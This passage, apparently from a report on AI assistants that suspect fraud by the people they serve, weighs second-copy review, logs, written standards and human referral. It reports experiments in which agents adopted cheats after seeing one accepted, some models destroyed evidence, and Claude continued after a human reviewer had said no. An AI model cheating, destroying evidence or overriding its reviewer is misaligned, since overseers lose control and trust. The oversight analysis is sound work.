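Before an AI acts on or dismisses a suspicion, another copy of the same model could judge the case without the AI's memory of its principal. This would be somewhat like sending a new inspector, which helped at medical device plants and in Florida's restaurants. It would take little compute and could happen for every payment.

Many experiments have already tested half of this idea by comparing a model's answers with and without memory. GPT-5.2, for example, rarely got a moral dilemma wrong until a memory system supplied a user's mistaken norm, so a memory-free copy would have caught most of its errors. But the experimenters knew the right answers, and a company that didn't would have to decide which copy to believe.

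The fresh copy should not automatically overrule the copy with the memory when they disagree, because it sees only one odd invoice and puts the chance of fraud at 6%, however many came before. If the copy with the memory is more suspicious, it may have found a real pattern. If it is less suspicious, it may know of an innocent explanation or may have absorbed the director's excuses. Either way, someone should check what in the record led the two copies to disagree.

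A better arrangement might give the second copy all the original invoices but none of the first copy's notes or verdicts, so that it could see the pattern without being influenced by earlier conclusions. The experiments by Kumaran and colleagues offer some support for this, since a model stopped favoring its first answer when they attributed that answer to a different model. The second copy would still depend on whichever documents the company had kept.

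Even then, the copy would differ from the original only in its memory, because both had the same training. If that training taught the model to be lenient with users, both will be lenient. Suppose each misses one fraud in five, and half of those misses come from a blind spot they share. About 11% of frauds would then get past both, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. A model from another developer should share fewer blind spots. In Rivasseau's simulation, some models destroyed the evidence every time and others never did, so which model is the second judge could matter more than whether it has a memory.

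### Logs and written standards

Keeping the raw evidence would correct the habit of storing verdicts. It would also help an innocent director, who could show what he had said. In tests so far, keeping the full conversation nearly solved the problem in one study but not in another. Agents can also pick up bad habits from raw records, as Vaid's agents did from the file of accepted cheats. Status labels helped in the legal-hold experiment, so a log should probably record what somebody checked as well as what happened.

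A complete log may be too long for a model to read at once, and it would contain private information about people who have done nothing wrong. A company might reasonably keep the full log where only investigators can open it and let the assistant work from summaries that link back to it. The company would then need to let the assistant check the full log before refusing a payment or reporting anyone.

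Fixed written standards are the natural remedy for normalization, because a rule such as "no payment without a purchase order" does not change when people stop following it. OpenAI's 2025 Spec included such a safeguard, telling the model not to let lower-ranking material, including its own previous messages, influence how it interpreted higher-ranking principles. The model's past approvals should therefore not change how it understands the rules.

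Writing a standard down does not ensure that a model follows it. Most of Vaid's agents ignored a rule against cheating once they had seen a cheat accepted. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests OpenAI has developed of how well its models follow the Spec. To detect drift, a tester could give the same cases to a model with no history, one with a year of proper approvals and one with a year of improper approvals. Applying rules strictly would also discard the veteran's knowledge. If the accounting software was losing purchase orders, an assistant that applied the rule rigidly would hold up every honest supplier's payment.

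### Referral to a person

A person can telephone the supplier, ask a colleague and take responsibility for the decision. Referring a concern to a person would therefore correct the AI's main weakness, which is that it can rarely check what its principal tells it. Referral also suits cases where the evidence justifies a question but not an accusation.

Referring the invoice to the director warns the suspect, while the ten-year clerk may just repeat the verdict already in the assistant's notes. Enron made a similar mistake in its choice of law firm to look into Sherron Watkins's concerns. A better choice would be an experienced insider who has never approved the director's invoices and can go to the board, as Cynthia Cooper could at WorldCom.

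People also stop reading requests that arrive too often. OpenAI's 2025 Spec warned that asking users to confirm trivial actions could lead them to confirm everything automatically. If an assistant raised every suspicion that had a 6% chance of being right, its reviewer would soon grow tired and inattentive, like an observer after long acquaintance. The assistant could instead group related signs into one query and say which ones somebody had already checked.

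The company also needs to decide in advance what happens when the reviewer says no. In the simulation with the fictional Amodei, a person had reviewed the evidence, and Claude continued anyway. Never deferring to the reviewer would put the assistant's judgment above everyone else's, but an assistant that always deferred would be useless against a corrupt reviewer. Slavkovik and colleagues' route to an independent auditor is a reasonable compromise, but the company has to set it up before there is anything to report, because a director who is stealing will not authorize it afterward.
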